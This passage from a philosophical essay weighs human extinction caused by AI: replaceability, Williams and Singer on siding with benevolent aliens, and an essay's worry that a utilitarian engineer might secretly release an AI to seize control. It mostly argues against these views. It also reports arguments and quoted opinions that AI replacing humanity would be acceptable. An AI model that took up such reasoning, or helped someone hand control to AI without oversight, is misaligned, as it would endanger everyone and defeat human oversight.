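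Sauchelli thinks that whether an AI could be one of us depends partly on what a person is. If people are essentially animals, no computer could be one of us, but if they are essentially minds, a machine with a mind enough like ours perhaps could be. A machine with your grandmother's memories, sense of humour and worries would have a fairly good claim. An AI that only wanted prime numbers would have a very weak one, even though people built it. The successors in our third outcome fall somewhere in between.

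But calling the machines human doesn't bring back any of the eight billion people the AI killed. It only affects how we describe the future after their deaths. Similarly, humanity would survive a plague that killed everyone except the Swedes, but that would be no comfort to a dying Kenyan.

Whether happy successors can make up for the dead is an old question, known as replaceability. National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) discusses it for animals, using the example of a farmer who kills a contented hen and replaces her with another that will be just as contented. On the "total" view, we should maximise the sum of happiness even if that means creating new beings, so the replacement may cancel the loss. On the "prior existence" view, we should consider only those who exist or will exist whatever we decide, so the new hen can't make up for the loss of the old one.

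Most people reject the total view for people, though they may accept something like it for hens. A man who murders his two children and then has three happier ones has not made things better overall. If that is because each murdered child had a life of her own to lose, the same reasoning applies to killing all eight billion people. Someone can still think Successors is less bad than Nobody, because there is music afterwards in Successors and only prime numbers in Nobody. That seems right to me as a comparison between two catastrophes, but it doesn't make it permissible to cause either one.

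### Which side are you on?

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case in which the killers have good reasons. Benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive. They know our history well, and they understand that we will never overcome our prejudices and that this part of the universe will never improve "until we are removed". Williams thought the only question left to ask humans who proposed to help the aliens would be "Which side are you on?"

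He did not claim that humans matter more than aliens from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He thought our concern for each other as human beings is one of the starting points of our ethics, so it needs no further justification. He denied that this concern resembles racism. Racists usually feel they have to give a further reason, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, whereas "there's a human being in there" is a good enough reason to run into a burning building.

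Singer was not persuaded. He replied that people have always asked "Which side are you on?" in wars and witch-hunts to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor, and that the right answer is the side of whoever is doing the right thing. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever conclude that humanity had to be removed, but if one did, he said, we should not let loyalty to our species decide. In a 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that he would side with the aliens if they gave full weight to human interests and their calculations were correct.

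Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much favouring our species has in common with racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Speaking of Research (2011), in *Gorgons Visit Earth*, doubts that moral aliens would experiment on another moral species, let alone attack it.

Williams seems right that we may resist, but we don't need loyalty to our species to explain why. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing you for your organs. You may fight him off even though killing you would save more lives, and a Martian may help you. People have a right not to be killed for the general good, whatever species the killer belongs to. Singer can't easily accept this reply, because he doesn't think such rights are fundamental, but most other people can.

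Readers on an internet forum argued about whether Singer had in effect endorsed genocide. One reader thought he had, because the aliens intend to eliminate humans, even if only as a means to a better world. The Armenian genocide, this reader wrote, was still genocide even if its organisers mainly wanted a strong Turkish state. The same reader rejected the defence that Singer was only choosing sides in a war that had already begun, arguing that a man who joined a war of extermination against Native Americans in 1800 could hardly excuse himself by saying that others had started it.

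Both answers are good. A person can aim to destroy a group as a means to something else, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a further motive is no defence. The aliens also come closer to genocide than the harvesting AI does, because they remove us for what they think humans are like, while the AI would have taken the same carbon from trees. The aliens' act falls short of genocide only because humanity as a whole is not a protected group. If they removed only the Belgians because they thought Belgian prejudices were incurable, it would be genocide even if they meant well.

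The comparison also suggests a reason to distrust the aliens' calculations. Many of the people who have carried out genocides believed that the world would be better without their victims, and they were wrong. Williams stipulates in his example that the aliens are right, but nobody who met them could be sure of that.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

Some people fear that Singer's answer already has supporters in the AI industry. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, claims that many people who work on AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same amount of electricity, a total utilitarian who applied the theory consistently would give them everything and leave nothing for us.

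The essay warns that someone might risk human extinction. It doesn't accuse anyone of planning extinction, and concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse it. But suppose voters decide to keep humans permanently in charge of everything. A utilitarian engineer might think this would deprive future AI systems of an unimaginable amount of happiness, and secretly release an AI that could take control. He would not want people to die out, but he might consider the risk worth taking.

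AI Frontiers distinguishes utilitarians from "accelerationists", who want more intelligence in the universe whether or not anyone enjoys it. Asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said "I think it would be OK" if we really were holding the universe back. Critch's personal estimate, which is not a survey result, is that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than us, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

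The rest of the evidence is weaker. It is largely about who has worked with, lived with or married whom in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. People in that movement have also done more than most to prevent extinction, and Schubert and colleagues used its newsletter to recruit some of the participants who took extinction most seriously. The essay could argue that some of these people may be using "human" in the wide sense, and so would fight a plague but not a takeover by happy machines. It would be fair to ask them about this, but the possibility isn't evidence of what they would say.

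Utilitarians, and people who work alongside them, have three main replies.

The first appeals to the rights of the living. Eight billion people have a right not to be killed, while AI systems that don't yet exist have no right to be created. A strict total utilitarian can't accept this argument, but few people hold that view. A utilitarian who holds the prior existence view can accept part of it, because he needn't count the happiness of machines that will exist only if he decides to make them. Once the machines exist, however, he has to count their happiness. If they get a thousand times more happiness than people do from the same amount of energy, he would have reason to divert energy from people to them, and only something like a right would protect people from this.

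The second reply is based on moral uncertainty. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro points out that we can't undo extinction. He thinks we are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be nearly certain that an AI has the correct moral principles and is applying them correctly. If a supposedly moral AI told us that we had to go extinct, it would be at least as reasonable to doubt the AI as to doubt ourselves. He adds that we might have good reasons to survive even if morality counted against it. Nick Bostrom, whose work AI Frontiers treats as a source of the danger, has said that he would keep a small part of the universe for humans even if that somewhat reduced total value.

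Uncertainty doesn't automatically protect us, however. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that total utilitarianism is true, and multiplies that by trillions of trillions of happy machines, the machines still win. A better argument for him is that he has no need to hurry. If AI systems could flourish for a billion years, waiting a century to check his reasoning would cost them

100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00001%

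of that time. So even a total utilitarian should wait if waiting makes a disastrous mistake slightly less likely. The engineer in the essay's example thinks he can't wait, because the voters are about to rule out AI control forever. But voters can change their minds, and the dead can't.

The third reply is that the machines may not feel anything. AI Frontiers says evidence is beginning to emerge that AI models behave as if they had pleasures and pains, but accepts that this isn't proof. Models learn from human writing, so we would expect them to talk about joy and misery whether they felt them or not. If they don't feel anything, replacing us with them would result in Nobody instead of Successors, and no one would be left to notice the mistake. This is the most practical of the three replies, since it applies even to someone who accepts every step of the utilitarian argument.

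The essay is right that total utilitarianism, with some assumptions about machines, implies that AI should replace us, but it doesn't show that people at AI companies would act on that conclusion. It proposes that the government should one day block the influence of utilitarians as "insider threats". Such a policy would be hard to apply fairly because it concerns what people believe. It would be better to make sure that no engineer, utilitarian or not, can hand over control to AI on his own. Training AI systems in another moral theory wouldn't be enough either. D'Alessandro argues that systems following standard versions of deontology, which is built around duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe.

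AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This explains why parents may put their own children first. But it also gives distant strangers less weight, and an engineer who talks to his AI for twelve hours a day may feel more closely connected to it than to any stranger in another country.

### The worse loss and the worse killer

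We can't tell from any of these views about outcomes how much to blame the killer. Suppose 80 million people turn out to be genetically immune to the pre-emptive AI's virus, while the polluting AI's waste heat kills everyone. The polluting AI causes the greater loss, and on a further-loss view the difference is enormous. But the pre-emptive AI tried to kill everyone and failed. If either of them is a moral agent, it would be odd to blame the pre-emptive AI less because some people happened to be immune.

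Torres's example of two worlds illustrates the same point with the same number of deaths in each. If a man kills 10 billion people and doesn't know whether another billion live on Mars, his guilt can't depend on whether they do. A further-loss theorist can say that the outcome was much worse if Mars was empty without having to say that the man was more guilty.

But it can matter what the killer knew about the further loss. An arsonist who knows that the only copy of a great novel is in the house disregards more than one who doesn't know it is there. Likewise, a killer who understands that he is ending human history, and doesn't care, disregards more than one who thinks that people will recover. Someone who agreed with Parfit and killed everyone anyway would be destroying what he thought mattered most.

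A good motive does little to excuse killing everyone. An engineer might release a virus that kills eight billion people to make room for AI systems that he sincerely expects to be happy. Because he killed them as a means to his end, he would be a murderer, just as he would be if he had done it for money. We might think him less cruel than a man who kills for fun, but he would still have decided for everyone else that their lives were worth exchanging for those of the machines. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, the outcome would be far worse than he expected, but he would be no more to blame, just as the executive whose AI killed everyone was no more to blame than the one who got a medal.

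If the happy machines came into existence only after the killing, they would not be guilty of it. They would be like children born on land that their grandparents had taken by massacring its owners. The machines might owe it to the dead to remember them and tell the truth about what happened, but nobody would be entitled to punish the machines for the killing.
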